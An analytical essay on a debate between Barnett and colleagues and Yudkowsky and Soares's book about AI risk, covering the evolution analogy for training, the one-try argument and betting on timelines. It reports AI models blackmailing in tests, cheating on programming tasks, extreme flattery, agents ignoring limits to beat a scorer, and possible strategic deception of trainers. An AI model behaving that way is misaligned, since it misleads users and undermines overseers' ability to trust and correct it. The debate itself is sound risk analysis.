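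The book's appendix also lists bad behaviour by real models, including blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery, as evidence of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that people do all these things, so the list fits a theory of human drives better. But people behave in so many ways that a theory of human drives rules out little until somebody specifies which behaviour would count as inhuman. The book offers a candidate, the strange ways models respond to inputs designed to confuse them. Barnett and colleagues set this aside because they see no reason to think superintelligent systems will face such inputs. That may be right, but it also protects their theory from evidence that doesn't fit it.

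Barnett and colleagues make a stronger case when they attack particular premises. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which produced people who like ice cream, a result no one could have predicted. Barnett and colleagues point out that evolution can alter only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, while training adjusts every connection in a network. They think training is more like a child's upbringing, which predicts fairly well what the adult will value. One commenter replied that developers adjust those connections only through a simple measure of error and a rule for reducing it, both of which would easily fit into DNA. On this view, developers have less detailed control than Barnett and colleagues suggest. The two sides disagree about how closely training determines motives, and experiments can provide evidence on that question.

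The book also argues that people will get only one try at making a system safe, because the system must already be safe when it first becomes able to defeat humanity. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI systems, like Microsoft today, can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and in which developers can find and fix problems. It would count against Barnett and colleagues if developers detected several failures but repeatedly couldn't fix them, and against the book if developers made a series of lasting fixes in increasingly capable systems.

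Other commenters defended arguments from logic, saying that some dangerous behaviour, such as strategically deceiving one's trainers, may appear only in very capable systems, so its absence from weaker ones is poor evidence that it will never appear. This is reasonable, but logic alone can't establish what training will produce. Another commenter called the word "alien" a distraction, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too, and wished that Barnett and colleagues had answered a better version of the argument than the book's. Someone else replied that the claim about alien preferences is central to Yudkowsky and Soares's case, so an argument without it would be a different one.

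The intrusion eight months later is weak evidence for either side over the other, because both can easily explain it. The agents ignored limits that they understood, as the book would lead us to expect. But they did it to get past a scorer, and Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking among the most plausible future risks. The intrusion does make it harder to treat reward hacking as a minor fault.

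One commenter put the probability that any single being will come to dominate all others within ten years below 0.001 per cent, and offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines for advanced AI. Someone who correctly predicts extinction can't collect on a bet, so the two sides discussed having the sceptic pay $1,000 at once and receive $2,000 at the end of 2034, adjusted for stock market growth. That bet would test when AI transforms the world more than whether it has dangerous goals. A bet on whether more varied training makes the next open model more reward-seeking would test a premise of the argument, and it could be settled while both sides are still alive.
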